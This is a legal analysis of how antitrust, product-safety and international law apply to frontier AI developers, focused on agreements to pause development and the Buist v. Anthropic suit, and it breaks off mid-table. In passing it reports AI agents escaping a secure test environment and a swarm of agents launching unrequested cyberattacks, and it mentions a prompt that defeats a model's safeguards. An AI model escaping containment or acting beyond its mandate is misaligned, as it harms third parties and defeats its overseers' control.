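# How existing competition, product safety and treaty law applies to frontier AI

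## The three bodies of law and how to tell which one applies

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies had legal duties before any legislature passed a statute on AI, because most commercial law applies to a business whatever it makes. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, issued a joint statement on automated systems with three other US agencies. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said at the time that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

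Three bodies of older law matter most for frontier AI. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, limits what rivals may agree to, how a very powerful company may behave and which companies it may buy. Product law holds companies responsible for unsafe goods, through rules that apply before a sale and claims for compensation after an injury. International law consists mainly of treaties and custom, which is practice that states follow because they regard it as binding. It governs states, and affects a developer mostly through the country that hosts it.

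Which body of law applies depends first on what the developer has done. It trains a model by running vast amounts of computation over data until the program performs well. It releases the model, either by letting people download the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) or by keeping the weights on its own servers and offering access online. It deals with rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models. The developer also buys chips and computing capacity, and sometimes whole companies. Its model may harm somebody, perhaps in another country.

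An agreement or a purchase can raise competition law questions, a release brings in product safety rules, and an injury can lead to a claim for compensation. More than one of these can apply to the same events. If two developers agree on a common safety test and a model that passed it later injures a user, competition law covers the agreement and product law covers the injury. Training on its own involves these bodies of law least, because a model that never leaves the company has reached no market or customer. Unless the developer has made an arrangement with a rival about the model, the older law most likely to matter is international law, through whatever duties it places on the host state.

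### Competition law

American competition law rests on three federal statutes, which the FTC describes in an overview. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and agreements in restraint of trade, though the Supreme Court has long read it to ban only unreasonable restraints. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and since 1976 companies have had to notify the government before large ones. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, bans unfair methods of competition and, separately, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The ban on deception matters here mainly because it covers the promises AI companies make about themselves.

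The European Union's core competition rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which a company holds when it has enough market power to act largely without regard to rivals and customers. A separate regulation covers mergers.

Authorities can apply all of these rules without an AI statute, even if no one has been injured and no product has been released. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a US Department of Justice inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform through which developers share open models. One worry is that the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips and software. A merger authority would have much the same concern about a railway that bought a grain elevator.

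Enforcement is partly public. The Department of Justice can prosecute intentional and clear violations of the Sherman Act, such as price-fixing, as crimes. The maximum penalties are $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. If the gain or loss from the crime exceeds $100 million, the maximum fine can rise to twice the gain or loss. State attorneys general enforce the states' own antitrust laws, many of which follow the federal ones. In Europe, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Hua and Belfield (2021) note in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of how EU competition law applies to cooperation between AI companies.

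Private parties can also enforce the rules. The Clayton Act lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for triple damages and for a court order against further violations. They need not wait for a regulator to act, so companies can be sued over an arrangement that regulators have left alone. In September 2026, paying subscribers sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Private claims can also far exceed any public penalty. Hua and Belfield give the example of a British suit against Mastercard that sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, after a European Commission decision that had imposed no fine.

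### Product law, before and after harm

Safety rules set out what a company must do before it puts a product on sale. EU law has two layers of these rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Some laws cover specific products, such as machinery and protective equipment, and a general regulation fills the gaps. The general regulation is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the General Product Safety Regulation.

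Its central requirement is that companies place only safe products on the market. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk, or only the minimum risk compatible with its use and with a high level of consumer protection. Before the product reaches the market, the manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and draw up technical documentation, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. Market surveillance authorities in each member state check compliance and can require a withdrawal, which stops a product in the supply chain, or a recall, which brings it back from consumers.

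Product liability law applies once someone has been harmed. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless, a rule known as strict liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive expressly counts software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the United States, most product liability law is state law, and much of it comes from court decisions.

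A market surveillance authority enforces safety rules and can act before anyone gets hurt, provided it has the staff and knowledge to judge the product. Liability instead depends on an injured person with the means to sue. If the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the Product Liability Directive requires the court to presume a defect, and the manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption. A developer that doesn't meet its safety obligations before release may therefore have to pay both a penalty to the authority and damages to the victim.

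### International law

States owe duties to one another under treaties and custom, and few of those duties depend on a particular technology. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* cites the International Court of Justice, which has affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons. By the same reasoning, the rule against intervening in another state's affairs applies when a government uses AI to influence a foreign election.

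Treaties and custom bind states as law, whereas companies have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights, in the words of Just Security. That responsibility does not give an injured person a claim in court. A treaty obligation usually reaches a developer when a state accepts it and then passes or applies a national law that the company has to obey. If the state accepts the obligation but does not pass or apply such a law, other states have a complaint against it, but the company has broken no law. Due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm arising from its territory, works this way.

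The EU's founding treaties are the main exception. Articles 101 and 102 are treaty provisions, but they bind companies directly, so for a developer they have the same force as an ordinary statute.

Enforcement between states is weak. An injured state may bring a case if an international court or tribunal has jurisdiction, turn to the UN Security Council, or impose sanctions. It may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in response to another state's wrongful act. All of these depend on a government's willingness to confront another, which it may lack when the other hosts the world's leading AI companies.

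### The rules side by side

| | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition law** | Companies | An agreement that restricts competition, an abuse of market power, or a merger that threatens competition | Competition authorities; US state attorneys general; private claimants | Fines, orders to stop, a bar on the merger, damages; in the US also prison and triple damages |
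| **Product law: safety rules before sale** | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain | Supply of a product on the market | Market surveillance authorities | Corrective measures, withdrawal, recall |
| **Product law: liability after harm** | Manufacturers; in the EU also importers and some other suppliers | Damage from a defective product | Injured people, through the courts | Compensation |
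| **International law** | Mostly states | A state's breach of a treaty or of custom | Other states; international courts; the UN Security Council | An end to the breach, reparation, sanctions, countermeasures |

### When the developer is in another country

Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, so a European authority must often ask whether its law applies to them. In competition law, that depends on where the conduct takes effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the test in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). Intel, an American chipmaker, had made agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China, and it argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over those agreements.

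The Court disagreed. EU law applies if companies implement their arrangement in the Union, or if they act elsewhere but an immediate and substantial effect in the Union is foreseeable. A probable effect is enough to count as foreseeable. The Court considered Intel's conduct as a whole. Because the Lenovo agreements were part of a strategy to keep notebooks with a rival's chips off the market everywhere, including Europe, Intel could not avoid EU law by arguing that few products were involved. The Court reasoned that companies could easily evade the rules if the law depended on where they signed an agreement. Two Californian developers who agreed to withhold a model worldwide would have trouble showing that their case was different.

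Congress enacted a similar limit in 1982, now codified as *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024). The Sherman Act does not apply to purely foreign trade unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on the business of an American exporter. That effect must also give rise to a claim under the Act. This exclusion does not cover import trade, so a foreign developer that sells access to American customers could hardly rely on it.

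Product law applies depending on whether the product has reached the local market. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, an online offer counts if the seller directs its activities, by any means, to consumers in at least one member state. Products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity also count, so a chatbot is not exempt just because it is free. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the Product Liability Directive makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable alongside it, so an injured person has someone nearer to sue. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

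### Law, standards and promises

Much of what people call AI governance consists of technical standards and voluntary commitments rather than binding law. Binding law is a rule that an authority or a court can enforce against a company whether or not the company has agreed to it. A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards body, of how to make or test something. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct. Standards and commitments can both acquire legal force.

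Standards can acquire legal force through presumptions. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard requested by the Commission, and a product made to it is presumed to comply with the law. The General Product Safety Regulation uses European standards in this way for the risks they cover. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but doing so makes it easier to satisfy the authorities, who may still act on evidence that the product is dangerous. Where no presumption applies, a safety assessment must take account of other material, including industry codes of good practice and the state of the art, so a document written as guidance can help determine what the law requires.

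The law on deception can make a company's promises enforceable. The FTC has warned companies that sell access to language models that they may face enforcement if they break their privacy promises, including those in advertising and terms of service, as MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported. A public promise to test every model before release might raise the same issue if customers relied on it when buying, but that is a further inference, since the warning concerned privacy. The FTC also keeps its powers when officials favor self-regulation. In September 2026, days after President Trump praised the industry's ability to police itself, the agency opened an investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an anonymous official in Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026).

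AI-specific rules are laws that apply to a company because it makes or uses AI. The best-known is the EU's AI Act, and several American states have passed their own. The future of these rules is in dispute. Executive Order 14365 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Asking how the law stands without AI-specific rules means setting all such measures aside and keeping every general law that would apply equally to a maker of cars or accounting software. Some general laws also contain provisions that suit AI in particular. The EU's new liability rules cover ordinary products such as toasters, but they include a provision on products that continue to learn after sale, which was probably written with AI in mind.

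### Three questions for any rule

Once the right body of law is in view, applying one of its rules to a frontier developer comes down to three questions:

1. Does the rule reach the conduct?
2. What does it demand?
3. Does that demand match the risk?

The Product Liability Directive applies to a developer outside Europe that offers a free chatbot to European consumers, because it treats software as a product and covers products supplied commercially for free. Under the Directive, the developer must compensate people injured by a defect in the chatbot. It is less certain that the General Product Safety Regulation applies, because it defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software.

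Compensation suits a case where a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, but it works poorly for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for cases where the defendant is insolvent. If the chatbot's model helps an intruder wreck a factory's control system, the factory's owner gets nothing under the Directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes. The owner would have to look for a claim in national negligence or contract law.

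## Testing an agreement between AI developers under US antitrust law

In the United States, an agreement between rival AI developers must comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Judges apply it in a fairly settled order. They first ask whether the companies agreed or merely acted alike. If there was an agreement, they decide whether it is one of the few kinds that are unlawful regardless of the reasons for them. If it isn't, they look at the harm to competition and then at the companies' justifications. A case that fails at the first step costs the developer fairly little, while one that reaches the last can take years.

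### Agreement or parallel conduct

A company that acts alone cannot break section 1. In September 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a secure test environment. A company can make that decision alone. If Google had studied the incident and paused for its own reasons, that would also have been lawful. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it stays lawful even when each company knows what the others are doing.

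In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging an antitrust agreement must include facts that, if true, make the agreement plausible. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional companies that emerged from the break-up of AT&T. None of these companies had seriously tried to compete in its neighbours' territory, and the subscribers inferred that they had agreed not to. The Court ruled against the subscribers because each company had its own business reasons to stay out of the others' territory. It required the facts at the outset partly because gathering evidence in an antitrust case is so expensive that innocent companies may settle to avoid it.

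The subscribers in *Twombly* had also quoted a chief executive, who said that moving into a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court noted that a judge could read the whole article containing the quote, in which he had also called that kind of expansion a poor business model. This matters to AI executives, who publish long essays about their industry, because a plaintiff who quotes one sentence from an essay lets the judge read the rest.

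An agreement does not have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody produced direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter, but they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to show an agreement, because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part.

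Passengers later based an antitrust claim on remarks to investors. In 2008 the chief executive of AirTran, an American airline, said it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to go first, because its largest competitor in Atlanta had no such fee. That competitor, Delta, announced one within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. A federal judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2010. The airlines won without a trial, but not until 2017.

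### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Most agreements between competitors fall under the rule of reason, which has three stages. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. If the plaintiff does, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit with a less restrictive arrangement.

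Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal without examining its effects on competition or the reasons for it. The rule covers a few kinds of agreement, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes output restrictions as agreements to limit the production, development or availability of products or services. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models fits that description.

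Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the rule on output. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could televise. Two universities that wanted to sell more of their games sued. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors under the per se rule because such agreements are so likely to harm competition.

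The Court instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, because a football league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, such as the rules of play and the schedule. The NCAA still lost. Its plan had reduced the number of televised games and raised their price, and the Court held that the NCAA had to justify such an obvious restriction even without a detailed study of the market.

A developer could try to use this exception, but the comparison with football is weak because OpenAI can train and sell a model without Google's help, while a football team needs an opponent to play a match. The exception better suits a shared technical standard, which has little value unless several companies adopt it.

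A more promising argument is that courts have little experience with agreements like these. The Supreme Court has said that the per se rule is appropriate only after courts have had considerable experience with the type of restraint. Judges have seen many agreements to sell less of an existing product, but fewer to improve a product more slowly, particularly when the companies keep selling everything they already have. However, buyers of AI models pay largely for improvement, so an agreement to slow it restricts much of what they are buying.

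Under the rule of reason, the harm to competition also depends on which developers have signed. If two small developers agree to slow down while the leaders carry on, customers can go elsewhere and competition hardly suffers. An agreement between the four or five most capable developers leaves customers few alternatives. A pause reduces the risk only if those same developers take part, so the more effective a pause is, the easier it is to prove that it harms competition.

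### The carmakers and the smog controls

American antitrust enforcers have previously challenged an agreement to slow a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the country's four main carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had pooled their patents, agreed not to seek publicity for their own advances and coordinated when they would install new equipment. The department also accused them of agreeing in 1961 to delay installing one device outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

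The companies settled that October through a consent decree, a court order that the parties negotiate. The decree barred them from conspiring to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls, restricted the technical information they could exchange, and required them to license the relevant patents for free. They admitted nothing, and no court decided whether they had broken the law, so the decree does not bind a judge in an AI case. But it does show that the government believed rivals must compete on the pace of innovation, even when no one alleged that they had fixed car prices.

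The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would delay models that might endanger it. The comparison is closer for safety research. The carmakers presented their patent pool as cooperation on a public problem, but it also gave each of them less reason to find a solution first. An agreement among AI developers that none would introduce a new safeguard until all were ready could have the same effect.

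Farmers also sued the carmakers for smog damage to their crops. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover damages under the antitrust laws, because their loss lay outside the market that the alleged conspiracy had affected. Antitrust law protects competition and the people who depend on it as buyers or sellers. It does much less for third parties, the people an AI slowdown is mostly meant to protect.

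### Safety as a defence

The leading case on safety arguments is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

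The Court held that the engineers' argument about bridges was irrelevant because Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, including better quality and safety. It did not find that the engineers were wrong. Under the rule of reason, courts assess whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and companies cannot argue that competition itself is harmful in their industry. The Supreme Court repeated the point unanimously in another case against the NCAA in 2021, when it refused special treatment to agreements that serve social goals other than competition.

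Developers can still defend an agreement on safety grounds if they can show how safety relates to competition. Most customers cannot tell whether a model would help someone to build a weapon or leak confidential files. A common test could let them compare products on safety, which would give developers a reason to improve it. The Court in *Professional Engineers* left room for this argument by accepting that ethical rules can promote competition. A promise not to build better models is much harder to defend this way because it gives customers no new information and leaves them with less choice.

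Felstead also gives an argument for treating frontier AI differently. Its risks are catastrophic and widespread, and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to a pause that begins only when a model fails a test and that independent monitors check. The economics behind this argument are sound. Competition improves safety when buyers care about it and can judge it, but the price of a subscription doesn't reflect the interests of people who aren't customers, such as many of those who might die in an epidemic that someone created with a model's help.

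The engineers, however, could have made much the same argument. A bridge collapse also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the society had expressly relied on public safety in its defense. The Court was willing to assume that competition might sometimes have bad results, but still left any exceptions to Congress.

The remaining differences are scale and remedy. Building codes, inspectors and licensing boards protect people from bad bridges, and an engineer whose bridge falls down can be sued. Anthropic acknowledges, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. After a large enough catastrophe, a lawsuit might be useless too. But the lack of a regulator also weakens the developers' case, because no disinterested body would check whether they had slowed down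 for safety or for profit.

Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used to agree on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. When the government sued, MIT defended the practice, and in 1993 an appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the practice had allowed more students who needed aid to attend these universities. But the court treated wider access partly as a benefit to consumers. The argument that an agreement would help prevent a catastrophe is therefore more likely to persuade a judge to use the rule of reason than to win the case under that rule.

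### From sharing flaws to agreeing a pause

Safety cooperation ranges from an email about a software flaw to an agreement to stop training models, and the legal risk rises as each company gives up more of its freedom to compete.

Sharing vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk. Suppose one developer finds a prompt that makes its model ignore its safeguards, and it warns two rivals whose models may have the same weakness. The companies may well have an agreement to exchange such warnings, but it doesn't limit anyone's output, and each company decides for itself what to do. A court would apply the rule of reason and would have trouble finding any harm to competition. A warning is riskier if it also reveals the next model's release date, capabilities or price, because rivals could use that information to avoid competing. The same limits apply to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share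 through the Frontier Model Forum.

Three developers might jointly pay for a shared set of tests for dangerous biological knowledge in their models, which would cost each of them less and probably produce better tests. Because these are real benefits to competition, the rule of reason applies, and the developers have a good argument under it. Sharing the results is riskier than sharing the tests, because results reveal how capable an unreleased model is and roughly how soon it will be ready. An outside evaluator can reduce that risk by reporting each result only to the developer concerned. Given what the government alleged against the carmakers, the agreement should also leave every participant free to run further tests and publish its own safety work.

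A common release standard is harder to assess because the same document can be advice or a restriction. If experts publish a threshold and each developer decides whether to meet it, customers can use it to compare models. If the developers promise one another not to release any model that falls short, they have agreed to withhold products. A court might still apply the rule of reason to that agreement, particularly if the threshold rests on evidence and anyone can meet it, but a threshold that no current model could pass would work as a ban on release.

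Standards can also shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition, but only if the procedure stops companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. Enforcing a standard can also lead to a lawsuit. In a 1961 case, the Court let a manufacturer sue after a gas industry association refused to approve its burner and the association's utility companies refused to supply gas for it. Cloud companies would be doing something similar if they agreed to deny computing power to any developer without a safety certificate.

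At the top of the scale is the pause. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds have been met. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly each one commits the participants:

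- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
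- **A formal agreement.** The developers promise one another to pause. This is the riskiest version, since a court may see an output restriction with no other purpose and condemn it per se.

Separate contracts with the auditor would give developers only limited protection from antitrust liability. The toy retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toymakers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each was willing to do so only if its competitors did the same. In 2000, an appeals court upheld a finding that the toymakers had agreed with one another through the retailer. A developer that signs the auditor's contract because its rivals are signing too would be in much the same position.

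### Why an effective pause proves its own agreement

The voluntary version carries the least legal risk, but it has already failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A developer that stops alone loses customers and its lead, while the technology advances almost as quickly without it.

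For a joint pause to work, each developer needs good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped. According to Anthropic's essay, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The participants would also need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating. But these are the terms of a contract, and if the developers write them down, the trigger, the inspection reports and the penalties prove an agreement, so a plaintiff no longer has to infer one from similar behaviour.

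Cartels have the same problem and solve it in the same way. A company that has agreed to produce less can profit by secretly producing more, so cartel members often exchange sales figures and punish cheaters. Judges and economists have learned to treat such monitoring as a sign of collusion. A well-designed pause would look very similar, even if every participant sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

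A measure that is harmless by itself can also become restrictive in context. If Anthropic gives an outside evaluator an office inside the company on its own initiative, the evaluator restricts nobody. But if several developers have agreed on a maximum rate of progress and the same evaluator checks that each complies, it helps enforce a restriction.

Felstead points out that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who need not follow a federal decision not to act against the companies. The lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if courts would eventually uphold it. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing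 of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

### Buist v. Anthropic

These questions are now before a court in the subscribers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693. Four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their only claim, under section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent other subscribers across the country, and they seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

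The alleged agreement began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

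Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate with each other. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

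*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describe the sequence of events in the complaint. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, although most concern public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| July | Executives sign a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
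| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay. Elon Musk writes "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agrees and commits OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the essay the right path forward | All four |
| 14 September | Altman says that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI does not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption | OpenAI |
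| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that three of the companies have been working together for several weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

#### Did the companies agree?

The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan, they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, much as the Supreme Court treated the cinema operator's letter in 1939. If the chief executives of four airlines had announced within a day of one another that fares should be higher, few judges would immediately dismiss a lawsuit.

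It is less clear what the executives accepted. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step, outside evaluators, which does not restrict what a company can build or sell. The second step would, and Amodei wrote that it needed government support. The essay also says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under *Twombly*, the judge can read these passages alongside the ones that the plaintiffs quote. The public statements also do not set a speed limit, a starting date or a way to decide whether a company has complied, so they may show that the four executives think the industry should slow down without showing that they agreed to slow it down.

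The July statement may be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when companies do something that would hurt them unless their rivals did it too. By signing a statement that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, the executives made it harder to explain any later slowdown as a set of independent decisions. Lehane's remark also helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were talking, but it does not show what they agreed to, and competitors may lawfully meet to discuss evaluators or cyberattacks.

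The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead despite the legal risk. They point out that Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune reported, and that Altman then said OpenAI need not wait for one. The inference is weak because people who ask for permission to do something have often not done it yet, and Altman may have meant work that needed no exemption.

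The evidence also varies by company. The July statement and Lehane's confirmation concern Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In these accounts, the case against SpaceXAI rests mainly on a three-word post by its chief executive, Musk, who might reasonably say he was endorsing an opinion rather than joining an agreement.

Amodei put more weight on legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", proposed legal speed limits and described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary and unilateral. Companies may generally lobby for a law together, even one that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. The essay supports Anthropic's claim that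 it is acting alone, but a judge may give it limited weight as evidence of what happened in September because it appeared after the lawsuit.

#### Which test, and what harm?

The plaintiffs want the court to treat any agreement between the companies as a restriction on output and quality. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false, and under *Professional Engineers* (1978) they don't need to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He accepts the danger but objects to the companies managing it by private agreement, which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. The companies would probably reply that they had at most discussed safety standards, and that a court should apply the rule of reason to something so unfamiliar. Without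 clear terms, a judge may find it hard to tell which description is right.

Even under the per se rule, private plaintiffs must show that the violation injured them. Antitrust plaintiffs have usually paid a higher price, but these subscribers say they paid the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. The theory is reasonable, because companies sell these subscriptions partly by promising access to their best models and steady improvements. The evidence is weaker. The alleged agreement dates from September 2026 and models take months to develop, so the plaintiffs concede that the effect had not yet appeared in products when they sued.

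This problem affects the plaintiffs' two requests differently. They must prove a loss that has already occurred to recover damages, but need only show that the agreement threatens to cause one to obtain an order against it. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models, so their claim for an order is stronger.

To calculate any loss, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. Amodei predicted in his first essay that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown. If subscribers kept receiving better models and nobody could show what they had missed, the plaintiffs could lose even if the companies had agreed. Releases can also slow for other reasons. OpenAI's decision to pause training after its agents escaped would have delayed its models even without an agreement. If extra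 testing made a model more reliable, some subscribers may have gained from the delay.

#### What could it cost?

A hypothetical example shows why companies take a claim like this seriously. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and an unlawful agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions by 10% for three months.

- They pay 10 million × $20 × 3 = $600 million in total.
- They lose 10% of that, or $60 million.
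- The court triples the loss, so the companies owe $180 million.

Each subscriber has lost $6 and would receive $18 before legal costs, which is too little for anyone to sue over alone. The case is viable only if the court certifies a class, which would let the four plaintiffs represent everyone else. They would need a method of proving the loss across millions of people to get certification, including both people who use the newest model all day and people who ask one question a week. Subscribers whose contracts require individual arbitration might have to drop out of the class.

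The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loss of value is 1%, the companies owe $18 million. If it stays at 10% but lasts a year, they owe $720 million. Plaintiffs who win also recover their lawyers' fees. Each company in an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, with no right under federal law to make the others pay a share. SpaceXAI could therefore have to pay for losses on ChatGPT subscriptions, so even a company with a good defence has a reason to consider settling.

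As of 3 October 2026, the date of Levine's latest update, the companies had not responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

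## Ways to get legal clearance for safety cooperation in the United States

No American court or agency will give rival developers a general ruling that their safety cooperation is lawful, but they can get partial clearance. Some routes satisfy regulators but leave customers free to sue, one reduces the damages the companies could owe, and a few can defeat a claim altogether. Most of these routes work better for companies that want to exchange warnings than for companies that want to jointly delay a model.

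Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discusses a possible delay before models are released. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, and earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Suppose three developers would each accept 90 days, but only if the other two did the same. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

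| Route | Time | Effect on the agencies | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful design** | Weeks | None, but a better defence | The same; triple damages remain |
| **Standards body** | Often a year or more | None, but a better defence | Lower damages for the body, not for its members |
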